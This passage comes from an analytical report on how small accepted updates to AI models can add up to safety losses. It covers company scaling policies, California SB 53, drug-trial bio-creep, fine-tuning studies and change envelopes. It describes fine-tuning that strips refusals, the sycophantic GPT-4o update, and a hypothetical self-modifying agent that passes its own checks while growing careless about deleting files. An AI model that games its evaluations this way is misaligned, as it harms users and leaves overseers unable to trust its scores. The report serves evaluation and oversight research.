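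Anthropic used to set numerical thresholds for cumulative change. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. Two updates that each doubled effective compute would together have reached the threshold, even if Anthropic had released another model in between.

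Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. In an addendum to the Claude Opus 4 system card, the company concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither criterion relative to Opus 4 and so did not require a comprehensive assessment. Opus 4 had been comprehensively assessed three months earlier, so it was both the previous version and a fully assessed model. Anthropic ran a set of safety tests on Opus 4.1 anyway and kept the same level of protection. If the next model had also met neither criterion relative to Opus 4.1, the rule would still have required a comparison with Opus 4.

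OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both rules let small changes accumulate until the next test, and neither limited how much behaviour could change in the meantime.

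The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every new frontier model that the company plans to release. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. The framework does not specify which earlier model to measure the increase against. If OpenAI measures from the previous release, a series of modest, expected gains could continue without a new assessment until the company releases what it considers a new frontier model. An increase can be large without being unexpected, so whether an update is covered depends partly on the company's forecasts.

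Google DeepMind's September 2025 version requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of the same model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The text is again unclear about whether "materially better" means better than the previous version or the last one the company assessed. Small gains would eventually trigger an assessment if the baseline is the last assessed version, but might never do so if it is the previous version.

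The older numerical triggers also had weaknesses. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards that took far more computing power to build. A judgement about capability reflects the risk more closely, but a company can still combine it with a stated baseline. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it compared new models with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment.

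### State law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not require a new outside audit.

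The law lets the largest developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but they must explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks. A developer could use either the last release or the last version with a report as its baseline. If it uses the last release, many small updates could add up to a large change without any of them counting as a substantial modification. The law doesn't rule this out, but the choice of baseline is public, so critics can object to it.

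SB 53 does add changes together to determine which models it covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. If the original training used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and each update used 0.05 × 10²⁶, the fifth update would bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and put the model over the threshold. California has no equivalent rule for adding up the changes in behaviour that follow such updates.

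## Whether small accepted changes add up in practice

Many of these rules let a developer release small updates without a new full assessment. How much that matters depends on whether small losses add up in practice. Simulations can show when each baseline allows a model to decline, but their results depend on assumptions about the updates. Evidence on real changes comes mainly from drug trials and fine-tuning experiments on language models.

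### Simulated updates to a medical test

Feng and colleagues simulated a program that sorts patients into ill and healthy. At every step, the developer proposed a new version, and the reviewer collected new cases and decided what to approve. The tolerance was 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity, and an update also had to be better on at least one of them. They ran each simulation 50 times.

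In one simulation, the proposed updates steadily make the model worse. Each lowers either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating between the two, so two updates in a row lower both by 1.25 points. In another, the proposed updates get better for 15 steps, then alternate between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives averages over the 50 runs. Specificity ended within half a point of sensitivity in every case.

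| Policy | Steady decline: updates accepted | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: updates accepted | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Incremental baseline | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Fixed reference | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| aACP-BAC (all approved versions) | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

Under steady decline, sensitivity fell by 7.3 points in 200 steps with the incremental baseline, although each accepted update lowered it by only about 0.8 points on average. Every proposal really was an acceptable replacement for the incumbent, so better measurement would not have helped. It would probably have sped up the decline, because the reviewer approves an update only after confirming its 1.25-point gain, and more data makes that gain easier to confirm.

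The fixed reference stopped the decline because a candidate that is worse than the original on both measures fails, even if it is close to the incumbent. aACP-BAC did about as well. In the worst 15-step window, the incremental baseline made an average of 1.18 bad approvals, while aACP-BAC made none in any of the 50 runs. Keeping the original would have been slightly better than either method, since the developer never offered a real improvement.

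When the proposed updates alternately improved and worsened, the order reversed. The original model detected only 69.7% of ill patients, so once the proposals had improved, most still beat it even as they got worse again. The fixed reference accepted 42 updates, and the model's performance rose and fell with the proposals. The model ended above the certified level, which is all a fixed reference protects, but it kept only half the gain that the incremental baseline kept, while aACP-BAC kept nearly all of it.

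The incremental baseline did well here partly because an update had to beat the incumbent on at least one measure. A declining version was apparently worse on both measures, so it failed. If the reviewer had required only non-inferiority, a 10-point fall spread over ten steps could have passed, because each 1-point drop would have been within the 5-point tolerance. A reviewer who wants to allow updates that only make the model cheaper has to give up this protection.

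Feng and colleagues designed these two simulations to provoke errors. They also simulated a developer who retrains the same kind of model as more data arrive. In that case there was little decline to prevent, and accepting every proposal worked best. Over 40 steps, average sensitivity was 92.2% with no checks, 84.0% with the incremental baseline and 82.5% with aACP-BAC. All three ended at about 95%, but the checks delayed the improvement, so patients would have had a less sensitive model in the meantime.

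Delay was also the main drawback when every proposal was a large improvement. In the paper's table, the incremental baseline and aACP-BABR (the policy that rewards proven progress) both reached a final sensitivity of 80.2%, but average sensitivity over the 20 steps was 77.1% with the incremental baseline and 75.7% with aACP-BABR. This conflicts with a sentence in the paper's text, which puts the average difference between the final models at 4%. The same sentence appears in the version that Feng and colleagues published in *Biometrics*.

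aACP-BAC failed when the population changed in a way that altered which version was better. In that simulation, every proposal was worse than the incumbent on average but better at certain times, and the policy sometimes approved one at such a moment. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, against 77.3% for the untouched original. Much of this gap reflects the point in the cycle at which the simulation stopped, since the averages over all 100 steps were 68.7% and 71.2%. Still, patients would have been better off if the reviewer had approved nothing.

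### Simulated chains of drug trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of drug trials to measure how often bio-creep occurs when the proposals aren't chosen to cause it. The first drug in each chain cuts the rate of deaths or other serious events by a third compared with a placebo. Ten non-inferiority trials follow, each testing a new drug that must keep at least half of the current standard's effect. In the main simulations, the standard is the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. The researchers ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions and counted those in which an approved drug was harmful or ineffective, meaning it cut the event rate by no more than about 9%.

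Approvals of ineffective or harmful drugs were rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. Even under the least favourable assumptions about new drugs, 6% of chains approved an ineffective drug and 1% a harmful one. In the most fully described case, new drugs were usually weaker than the first, yet the median standard after the last trial was as good as the first drug. The results spread out over time, and by the end the standard cut events by 22% or less in 1 chain in 20 and by 41% or more in another 1 in 20. Updates that randomly raise or lower an AI model's score produce the same pattern.

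The count misses milder declines, however. A chain that ended with a drug half as effective as the first would not appear in it.

Bio-creep became more common when the effect of a drug changed from one trial to the next. These trials have no placebo group, so researchers estimate the new drug's benefit by adding its difference from the standard to the benefit the standard showed in earlier trials. If the standard now works less well, the estimate is too high. Everson-Stewart and Emerson modelled this by letting the share of patients who respond to any of the drugs fall from 95% to 45% over the chain. Up to 16.3% of chains then led to approval of an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9% to approval of a harmful one. Running trials until 500 events, instead of 100, lowered the highest rate for ineffective drugs only to 10.2%.

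An AI reviewer who relies on the original model's old score makes the same mistake, but can avoid it by running the original model again. Drug researchers often can't repeat a placebo comparison for ethical reasons.

The first trial had an outsized influence. Chains that led to the approval of a useless drug tended to begin with a trial that overestimated the first drug. In half of these chains, the first such approval came in the ninth trial or later. Researchers who ignored the uncertainty in the standard's estimated effect did far worse, approving ineffective drugs in up to 48% of chains and harmful ones in up to 36%.

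Most of these simulations drew every new drug from the same pool, however good or bad the current standard was. AI updates differ because the developer usually builds each one from the incumbent, so the candidate inherits earlier losses. The study's nearest equivalent is a set of simulations in which the pool moves with the standard. When a typical new drug was as good as the current standard and new drugs varied little, only 0.2% of chains approved an ineffective drug. When patients on a typical new drug had about 10% more events than on the current standard, 23.3% of chains approved an ineffective drug and 12.7% approved a harmful one. With a pool that did not move but was otherwise the same, no chain approved an ineffective or harmful drug.

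These figures also assume that fewer patients respond over time, so they combine two causes of bio-creep. But the contrast with the fixed pool suggests that AI updates could be more prone to bio-creep than new drugs, if most updates do worse on the measure than the version they replace.

### The record of real trials

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the tolerances in 174 non-inferiority trials from public registers and four leading medical journals. For each trial, they calculated the probability that a treatment that passed was worse than the standard. That probability depends on what share of the treatments entering such trials are worse, so they tried three assumptions about that share.

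| Treatments worse than the standard before testing | Average share worse among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

A non-inferiority test with the usual tolerances therefore screens out only some inferior treatments. Gladstone and Vach focus on the middle row, where the median trial had a 56% chance of having accepted a worse treatment. They conclude that most trials don't protect patients against an average decline.

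It is less clear whether such a decline has happened. Two studies, one by the same researchers, found that the average new treatment in non-inferiority trials was about as good as the standard. This best fits the first row of the table, where most accepted treatments are improvements. The averages may still hide a decline in particular fields. Under the middle assumption, the median chance of having accepted a worse treatment was 40% in cancer trials, but 63% in psychiatry and diabetes trials, where researchers used looser tolerances.

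Gladstone and Vach's figures describe single trials, not a chain from one standard to the next. Fleming's near miss with antifungal drugs involved a chain, but the committee stopped it. Doctors still warn about other chains. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, points to stents and artificial valves that manufacturers test only against earlier generations. *A victim of its own progress* calls the risk in migraine prevention "not theoretical" and recommends basing tolerances on the comparator's original placebo trials, which would partly restore a fixed reference.

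A trial can also miss a loss because something makes the two groups look alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly, if an AI test runs the old and new models behind a filter that blocks most harmful answers, their scores may be nearly equal even though the new model refuses far less often. Also testing them without the filter would reveal the difference.

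### Fine-tuning and the direction of safety losses

Small losses build up most easily if they tend to go in the same direction. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that safety losses often do, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that this rate rose in two open models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, after fine-tuning on maths problems, on judging the tone of film reviews, and on code. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) describes how, over a sequence of updates, later training for new abilities often undoes earlier safety training.

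In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained several families of models on a series of specialised tasks. They found that training examples with large gradients, which change the model's weights most, did the most damage, moving the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Leaving these examples out preserved more of the safety training, whatever the order of the tasks.

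If updates on very different subjects all pull a model back towards its earlier self, their losses will add up instead of cancelling. Suppose that safety training raised a model's refusal rate from 20% to 98%, and that every later update undoes 1% of the remaining gain. The first update lowers the rate by 0.78 points and the tenth by 0.71, so each would pass an exact check against the incumbent with a tolerance of 1 point. The losses shrink as the model approaches its old behaviour, but so slowly that after ten updates the refusal rate has still fallen by 7.5 points.

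Developers can't always predict the direction of a change from the subject of the training data. *AlignGuard-LoRA* cites evidence that safety declines faster when the new data resemble the data used for safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) instead describes the damage as systematic and dependent on the task, not on similarity. If the second paper is right, a developer can't rely on unrelated data to preserve safety and has to test each update.

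### Large losses from a single update

Many of the losses in these experiments are too large to go unnoticed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) began with models that answered none of the harmful requests in a standard test. In one setting, fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised the attack success rate to 83%. Avoiding the examples that conflicted most with the safety training reduced this to 54%. Any reviewer who ran the test would have rejected both versions, whichever baseline they used.

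The fall can also happen quickly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites experiments in which LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused far fewer harmful requests within five gradient steps of ordinary instruction training. A gradient step is a single adjustment of the weights, and one model update normally contains many. A reviewer who tests only finished updates would then see the whole drop in refusals at once.

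*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows a more gradual decline in safety over one training run, measured after successive epochs (complete passes through the training data). When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on deliberately harmful data, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 epochs. Several methods designed to protect safety delayed the rise, but none stopped it.

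If the developer had released a new version after each of the 20 epochs, the attack success rate would have risen by an average of nearly 5 points per release. A tolerance of 1 point would have stopped the series, because at least one release must have exceeded it. On maths and code, the attack success rate also rose, but less, while accuracy on the task kept improving. These results are closer to the conditions for bio-creep, since the developer has a good reason to accept each version and the loss in safety is smaller.

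Epochs are still an imperfect substitute for updates. They repeat the same examples, whereas an update usually brings new data and may include new safety training. Also, nobody decided after each epoch whether to accept the model. An acceptance test would have blocked the worst versions and made the developer try something else.

Usama and Qadir's chain of four updates is a closer match, but they counted changed decisions, which is different from a loss of safety.

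### Why small losses are hard to see

Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to measure the small losses that matter most for accumulation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Safety scores varied with the random seed, even between versions trained on the same data with the same settings, and with the sampling temperature. These effects were often substantial, so a one-point difference between two versions may be weak evidence of what the update changed.

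Sampling error alone is a serious problem. Suppose that an update lowers a model's refusal rate from 98% to 97.2%, and that the reviewer tests each version on a separate set of 1,000 harmful requests. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the loss. What happens next depends on the burden of proof:

- If the reviewer blocks only updates with a statistically significant loss, this one passes about four times in five.
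- If the reviewer uses a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 1 point, it passes only about one time in 20.

The update would need about 45,000 requests per version to have an even chance of passing the non-inferiority test. A strict test of moderate size therefore offers more protection against bio-creep than the n × ε limit suggests, because it rejects most updates whose losses come close to the tolerance. It also rejects many harmless updates. In this example, an update with no loss would pass only about a third of the time. Developers who want to avoid these rejections may prefer the weaker rule, which lets small losses build up.

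After ten such updates, 1,000 requests per version are plenty to detect the 8-point difference from the original.

### Agents that accept their own changes

An agent that can rewrite its own prompt, memory or tools may try hundreds of changes in the time a company takes to release one model. A simple rule is to keep a change if the new version solves more tasks than the current one, but chance plays a large part in that comparison. Suppose the agent tests each change on 200 new tasks and the two versions get different results on 20 of them. A change that truly lowers the success rate by half a percentage point will look like an improvement about a third of the time, while one that raises it by the same amount will look like an improvement only half the time.

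Whether the agent gets better or worse then depends on the changes it proposes. If half are good and half are bad, it slowly improves. Once more than about 60% are bad, it gets worse. If 80% are bad, the agent accepts about 36 of its first 100 proposed changes, each after seeing a better score, and loses about 8 points overall. The same reasoning applies to Gladstone and Vach's table, since the results of a weak test depend heavily on the quality of what is being tested.

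*Pay Only for Disagreement* describes a stricter rule that Shawn (2026) designed for agents that modify themselves, and reports that Shawn also warns against accepting changes greedily. The rule looks only at tasks where the agent's old and new versions get different results, and treats the evidence as a series of bets. In a simple form of the rule, the agent starts with a stake of 1, bets on the new version before each result, and keeps the change only if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

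This rule requires proof of an improvement, so a correctly accepted change can't lower the measured score. But it also slows progress. Even with the best possible bets, confirming a half-point gain in the example above would take roughly 24,000 tasks. An agent would have to look for larger improvements or combine several small ones before testing them.

The rule also protects only what the agent measures. A change might help the agent finish more tasks by making it less careful about deleting files. If the test counts only finished tasks, the agent will accept this change and others like it, and it can keep getting less careful while its score improves at every comparison. Lonkar's proposal to hold protected capabilities to a fixed reference is meant to prevent this, but it works only for capabilities that someone has thought to protect.

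### GPT-4o as a single bad update

The best-known faulty update to a deployed language model made GPT-4o unusually agreeable in April 2025. The shift was sudden, and users noticed it quickly. OpenAI explained the following month that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, and that its pre-release tests had not specifically tracked this kind of flattery.

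The model changed noticeably in a single release, so this episode doesn't show that small accepted updates add up. A suitable test would have caught the problem against either the previous version or an older one, and without such a test, neither baseline would have helped. The combination of changes does resemble accumulation on a small scale, because developers can judge several changes separately against the same current version and then release them together. Testing the complete update avoids this, as the FDA advises for simultaneous changes to medical software.

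Reversing the update worked because the previous version was still good. After a slow decline, the previous version would be almost as bad as the current one, so the developer would have to go back much further and lose every improvement made since then. Users may also take longer to report a gradual change, since they have no sudden difference to complain about.

### What deployed models have shown

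Deployed models change, sometimes without notice. But the 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions and Facchini's repeated tests measured only the total change, which could have come from one large update or many small ones. Sheng and Lu measured individual updates, but those updates raised average accuracy.

A developer could settle the question for its own models by running the same safety test on every release, with the same requests, grader and settings, and publishing all the scores. Comparing each release only with its predecessor on the newest test is less informative. If one report shows a fall from 98.0% to 97.6%, and the next shows a fall from 96.5% to 96.1% on a harder test, both falls look negligible, but readers can't tell how far the latest model is from the first unless someone runs both models on the same test.

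Small losses can add up only if most updates worsen the model on the same measure and later training does not reverse the decline. Reviewers must also accept each loss, either because they have enough data to prove that it is within the tolerance or because they block only proven losses. Laboratory experiments suggest that fine-tuning tends to reduce safety, though often by too much to pass review. Among deployed models, researchers have documented repeated updates, unannounced changes and at least one serious fault that passed review. They do not yet seem to have published a case in which a deployed model's safety declined through a series of small, individually accepted losses. Few outsiders could have detected such a decline, since they rarely have access to every version.

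## Whether the original stays usable when updates are meant to change the model

Developers update a model because they want it to behave differently. A critic of the fixed reference can therefore object that comparing the current model with the certified original soon becomes uninformative. If a third of the current model's answers differ from the original's, a reviewer who knows only that figure can't tell whether the developer has improved the model or let its safeguards weaken.

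The objection applies mainly to measures of changed behaviour. A reviewer can still check whether the current model refuses as many harmful requests as the original did, even if much else has changed. But quality checks cover only what someone has thought to test, and gains can hide losses in an average score. Counting changed answers would catch more, if the reviewer could separate the intended changes from the rest.

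### Declaring where an update may act

Usama and Qadir separate the two by having the developer commit to a declared change envelope, the set of inputs on which the update may change the model's decisions. The envelope can be a rule (such as "all questions in the medical category"), a written scope that a fixed AI judge applies to each input, or a score with a fixed cut-off. US and EU regulators already exempt some changes that developers declare in advance, but they need evidence that an update stayed within the declaration.

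Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the envelope's description. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. When the developer later reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the description hasn't changed. Without this step, the developer could train first, define the envelope to include every decision that changed, and report no unintended changes.

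After training, the reviewer runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same current traffic. Leakage, written λ, is the share of inputs outside the envelope on which their decisions differ. Like DISCERN's label-free route, this measurement doesn't require knowing the right answers. The reviewer also has to report the envelope's size, since an envelope that covered every input would always give zero leakage.

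If m is the share of inputs inside the envelope and a is the share of those on which the decision changes, the overall disagreement rate is

ρ = m × a + (1 − m) × λ

In one of Usama and Qadir's tests, the envelope covered 8.9% of inputs and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions inside it. Those changes alone made the overall disagreement rate at least 2.1%. A reviewer with a 1% tolerance for overall disagreement would have had to reject the update, while a tolerance loose enough to accept it would also have allowed unintended changes. Setting the tolerance on λ avoids this problem because the size of the intended change no longer matters.

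The reviewer needs a test that stays valid however often they check the results, such as a betting test like Shawn's for self-modifying agents, in which the stake must grow from 1 to 20. Suppose the tolerance is 2% and the reviewer bets that there is no leakage. Each unchanged decision multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, and a changed decision reduces it to zero, so certification takes 149 unchanged decisions in a row.

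Since a single changed decision would end that test, Usama and Qadir divide the stake among ten bets, nine of which allow for some leakage. Certifying an update with no leakage then takes 172 inputs, and certifying one with a true leakage of 1% takes about 1,070 in a typical simulation. A reviewer who instead recalculated an ordinary confidence limit after every five inputs wrongly certified a third of the simulated updates whose leakage was exactly 2%.

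The developer should commit to the tolerance as well as the envelope. Usama and Qadir left the tolerance out of their hashes, so they had to apply a stricter version of this test to account for the four tolerances they might have chosen.

### How far real updates leak

Usama and Qadir trained updates for two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured leakage on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. A medical and a legal update each used 2,000 exam-style questions from their respective fields. A third update taught the model a company policy of filing science and technology news under business. Most of the training used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the existing weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

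Only about 7–36% of the decisions these updates changed were within their declared scope. The policy update did what the developer wanted, refiling 83% of the science articles. But on Qwen it also changed 21.8% of decisions on unrelated questions, and accuracy on those questions fell by 10.5 points.

Much of the damage occurred because the model had partly learned to choose option C over option D whatever the question was. The training articles always listed "business" as C and "science and technology" as D. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the loss of accuracy disappeared and leakage on Qwen fell to 7.9%, which was still about ten times the noise between two runs of the unchanged model.

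A developer can't solve this by describing the scope more carefully. When an AI judge rated how well each question fitted the update's purpose, its ratings were little better than chance at predicting which decisions outside the scope would change. A short pilot training run usually predicted these changes much better, but to keep leakage at 5%, the developer would have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic open to change.

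### Anchoring an update to the incumbent

The developer can instead train the update to leave other decisions alone. In anchoring, the developer collects ordinary questions, records how likely the incumbent is to give each answer, and penalises the candidate for moving away from those probabilities. Training then minimises

task loss + β × average KL(incumbent‖candidate)

The task loss measures how badly the candidate does on the new material, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over the anchor questions, which need no correct answers. The table gives results for β = 1. "Gain" is the intended effect in percentage points: higher accuracy for the medical and legal updates, and more science articles filed under business for the policy update.

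| Update | Gain, plain | Leakage, plain | Gain, anchored | Leakage, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 2.2 | 9.9% | 2.2 | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 8.1 | 9.5% | 6.9 | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 82.7 | 21.8% | 84.3 | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 1.3 | 15.9% | 2.5 | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 8.8 | 15.6% | 11.7 | 3.1% |
| Llama, policy | 83.1 | 30.5% | 83.9 | 2.7% |

None of the plain LoRA updates could be certified, even at a tolerance of 5%. With anchoring, all six could be certified after 200–1,750 unlabelled inputs, although some needed a stronger penalty than the one in the table. The results held when Usama and Qadir retrained the models and tested them on questions they had set aside until the end.

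Anchoring reduced the medical gain on Qwen, though the table is too coarse to show it. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, the plain update raised accuracy by 2.8 points and the anchored versions by only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring did not reduce Llama's smaller medical gain. A hospital might reasonably prefer the full gain on Qwen and accept more change in the model's other behaviour, but it would then have no certificate for that behaviour.

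Simpler remedies worked less well. Applying only a quarter of the trained change cut leakage to 4.4–7.5%, but it also reduced the policy update's gain in refiled articles from 83 points to 36–45. Another remedy keeps both models and sends a question to the new one only if a judge places it within the declared scope. This prevents leakage entirely, but the judge identified only 63–77% of in-scope questions, so this approach lost 10–25% of the intended change.

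The anchor questions must have the same format as the traffic they protect. Multiple-choice questions from other sources worked nearly as well as those from the test pool, while ordinary chat text left leakage at 8.4–30.0%. Anchoring also reduced leakage with reinforcement learning, and with full fine-tuning only when each training step was small. On a third model, Mistral-7B, no version passed reliably.

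### Drift over four updates

To cover a series of updates, let Lₜ be the share of all inputs that lie outside the envelope of update t and on which that update changes the decision. For inputs outside every declared envelope, the drift from the original after n updates is at most

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

The reasoning is the same as for the triangle inequality, because any changed decision on an input outside all the envelopes was a leak in at least one update.

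Usama and Qadir applied four updates, each on top of the last: a medical update, a legal update, a policy update, and a set of edited facts. They then measured how many decisions outside all four envelopes differed from the original model's.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Drift after four plain updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Drift after four anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Limit from adding the four certificates (anchored) | 12.0% | 17.6% |
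| Limit from certifying directly against the original (anchored) | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The last two rows are the best evidence against the objection that the original becomes useless after deliberate changes. If a regulator allowed 10% drift outside the declared envelopes, both anchored models would pass a direct comparison with the original but fail if the certificates for each step were added together. So the original was still a usable baseline after four deliberate changes, and comparing with it gave a much tighter limit on drift than adding up the steps.

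Changing the order of the updates made little difference to the anchored series on Qwen, where drift never exceeded 4.1%. Drift peaked at 56.3% with plain updates in the new order. In the first order, however, anchoring weakened the fact edits, reducing their effect from 44.8 to 32.4 points on Qwen and from 60.2 to 51.7 points on Llama.

Usama and Qadir tested four small updates to multiple-choice behaviour, far less change than a commercial model goes through. They did not test large rounds of training on many tasks at once, or repeat the series on the questions they had set aside. They also anchored each update to the version just before it, so small leaks could still build up over a longer series. A developer could anchor to the certified original instead, but would have to leave out the inputs on which earlier updates had deliberately changed the model's behaviour.

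### What the envelopes exempt

The bound covers only inputs outside every envelope, and each update can add another envelope. In the four-update test, the envelopes covered 18.4%, 11.1%, 8.9% and 2.2% of the questions, or about 41% in total. A developer who kept declaring new envelopes could eventually exempt most of the model's behaviour from the bound, and the measured drift might fall because fewer inputs counted towards it.

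The reviewer should therefore report the total share of traffic that the envelopes cover, and could require a full audit when that share exceeds a set limit. Measuring undeclared changes as a share of all inputs can also understate their effect on the inputs that remain protected. If the envelopes cover 60% of traffic and undeclared changes affect 4% of all inputs, 10% of the decisions outside the envelopes have changed.

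Inside an envelope, the developer may change the model's answers but not make them worse, so the reviewer needs a quality test. The certified original can still serve as its baseline. If a medical update changes a fifth of the answers to medical questions, the reviewer can measure that change against the original and also check whether the new answers are right at least as often as the original's.

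An average over all traffic can also hide a small group of inputs for which an update changed almost every answer. In another test, Usama and Qadir trained Qwen on 400 false statements to see whether it would adopt them. With anchoring, overall leakage was 5.3%, but the update changed 89% of the answers to closely related questions about other subjects. These questions made up only 3.6% of the traffic, so the average stayed low. Usama and Qadir recommend that developers declare and certify important groups of inputs separately.

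Even a precise measure of change doesn't show whether the change is harmful. After the medical update, Usama and Qadir gave the models 720 unsafe prompts. In one training run on each model, about 2% of the decisions to refuse or comply changed. Nearly all of Llama's changes were new refusals, while Qwen newly complied with 1.2% of the prompts and newly refused 0.8%, a difference that a reviewer who saw only the 2% would miss. About half of Qwen's total change was within the noise between two runs.

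Improvements count as leakage too. The plain medical update made Qwen slightly more accurate outside medicine, and anchoring removes such gains along with the losses. To find out whether the leaked changes did any harm, someone has to judge a random sample of them, as DISCERN requires for disagreements in general.

### Noise between identical models

Grouping requests differently can change which of two almost equally likely answers an unchanged model gives, and a reviewer can't certify any change smaller than this noise.

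The model makes one such choice when it answers a multiple-choice question, but hundreds in a long reply, where each affects the text that follows. When Usama and Qadir regrouped the requests to the unchanged Qwen model, 83% of its chat responses differed in wording, and an AI judge found that 21% differed in substance. For Llama, the figures were 32% and 11%. No update could qualify for a certificate for open-ended chat, even at a tolerance of 10%.

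Making the computation independent of batching would remove this noise for identical models, but it would probably not solve the whole problem. Usama and Qadir also made a tiny random change to the weights and ran the altered model in the same batches as the original. The substance of 23% of Qwen's responses and 28% of Llama's still changed. Long replies are so sensitive to small changes in the weights that almost any update will alter many of them.

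The plain updates changed the substance of 40–51% of chat responses. The anchored updates changed 23–25% on Qwen, about as many as the tiny random change did, and 28–36% on Llama. Anchoring therefore seems to help with chat, although the test can't certify that it does. The figures also depend on an AI judge whose error rate Usama and Qadir did not check against human judgements.

A reviewer can reduce the noise by comparing decisions instead of whole replies. Decisions such as refusing a request, recommending a doctor's visit or approving a loan are less likely to vary with the wording. But the reviewer will then miss changes that leave the decision the same, such as worse advice from a model that still recommends seeing a doctor.

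Noise also limits how long step-by-step certificates remain useful. Even for multiple-choice decisions, noise makes a tolerance well below 1% per update unrealistic. At the 5% tolerance that most of the anchored updates met, the guaranteed limit on total drift reaches 100% after 20 updates. A direct comparison with the original is subject to the same noise only once.

### When tests and graders age

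The tests reviewers run on a preserved original change, even though the original does not. A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 widely used tests, and according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, 29 of them showed high or very high saturation. Of the tests more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 tests had private questions. Larger tests tended to be less saturated.

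A saturated safety test can still reveal a serious decline. If a model that refused every request on the test starts answering a tenth of them, its score falls to 90%. But the test can miss a decline that affects only harder cases. Suppose that, over ten updates, a model's refusal rate for disguised requests falls from 90% to 70%, while it still refuses every plainly worded one. If the test contains only plain requests, the original and the current version will both score 100%.

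In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described its standard test of disallowed content as relatively saturated and no longer useful for detecting incremental changes in safety. It built a harder test and said it would soon stop publishing results for the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card for new versions of the models in ChatGPT, uses the harder test, which contains conversations that earlier models handled badly.

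OpenAI warns in the same card that readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details change over time. The figures it gives for older models are for their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. Readers therefore can't measure cumulative drift by comparing scores from successive cards.

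The card does compare GPT-5.6 Sol with the previous production model, GPT-5.5 Instant as updated in June. OpenAI found statistically significant differences in only two categories of disallowed content, gore and sexual content. The new model did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users. This is useful evidence about one update, but the baseline is the model being replaced, and the next card may use a later version as its baseline.

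A change in grading can shift scores as much as a real change in the model. OpenAI adjusts its scores on health questions for answer length, because longer answers tend to score higher. On the hardest set, the adjustment raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 27.1 to 31.4. A reviewer who compared the adjusted score with an older model's unadjusted score would credit the new model with 4.3 points that came only from the grading. OpenAI avoids this by applying the same adjustment to all the models in the table, including GPT-5.3 Instant from two generations earlier.

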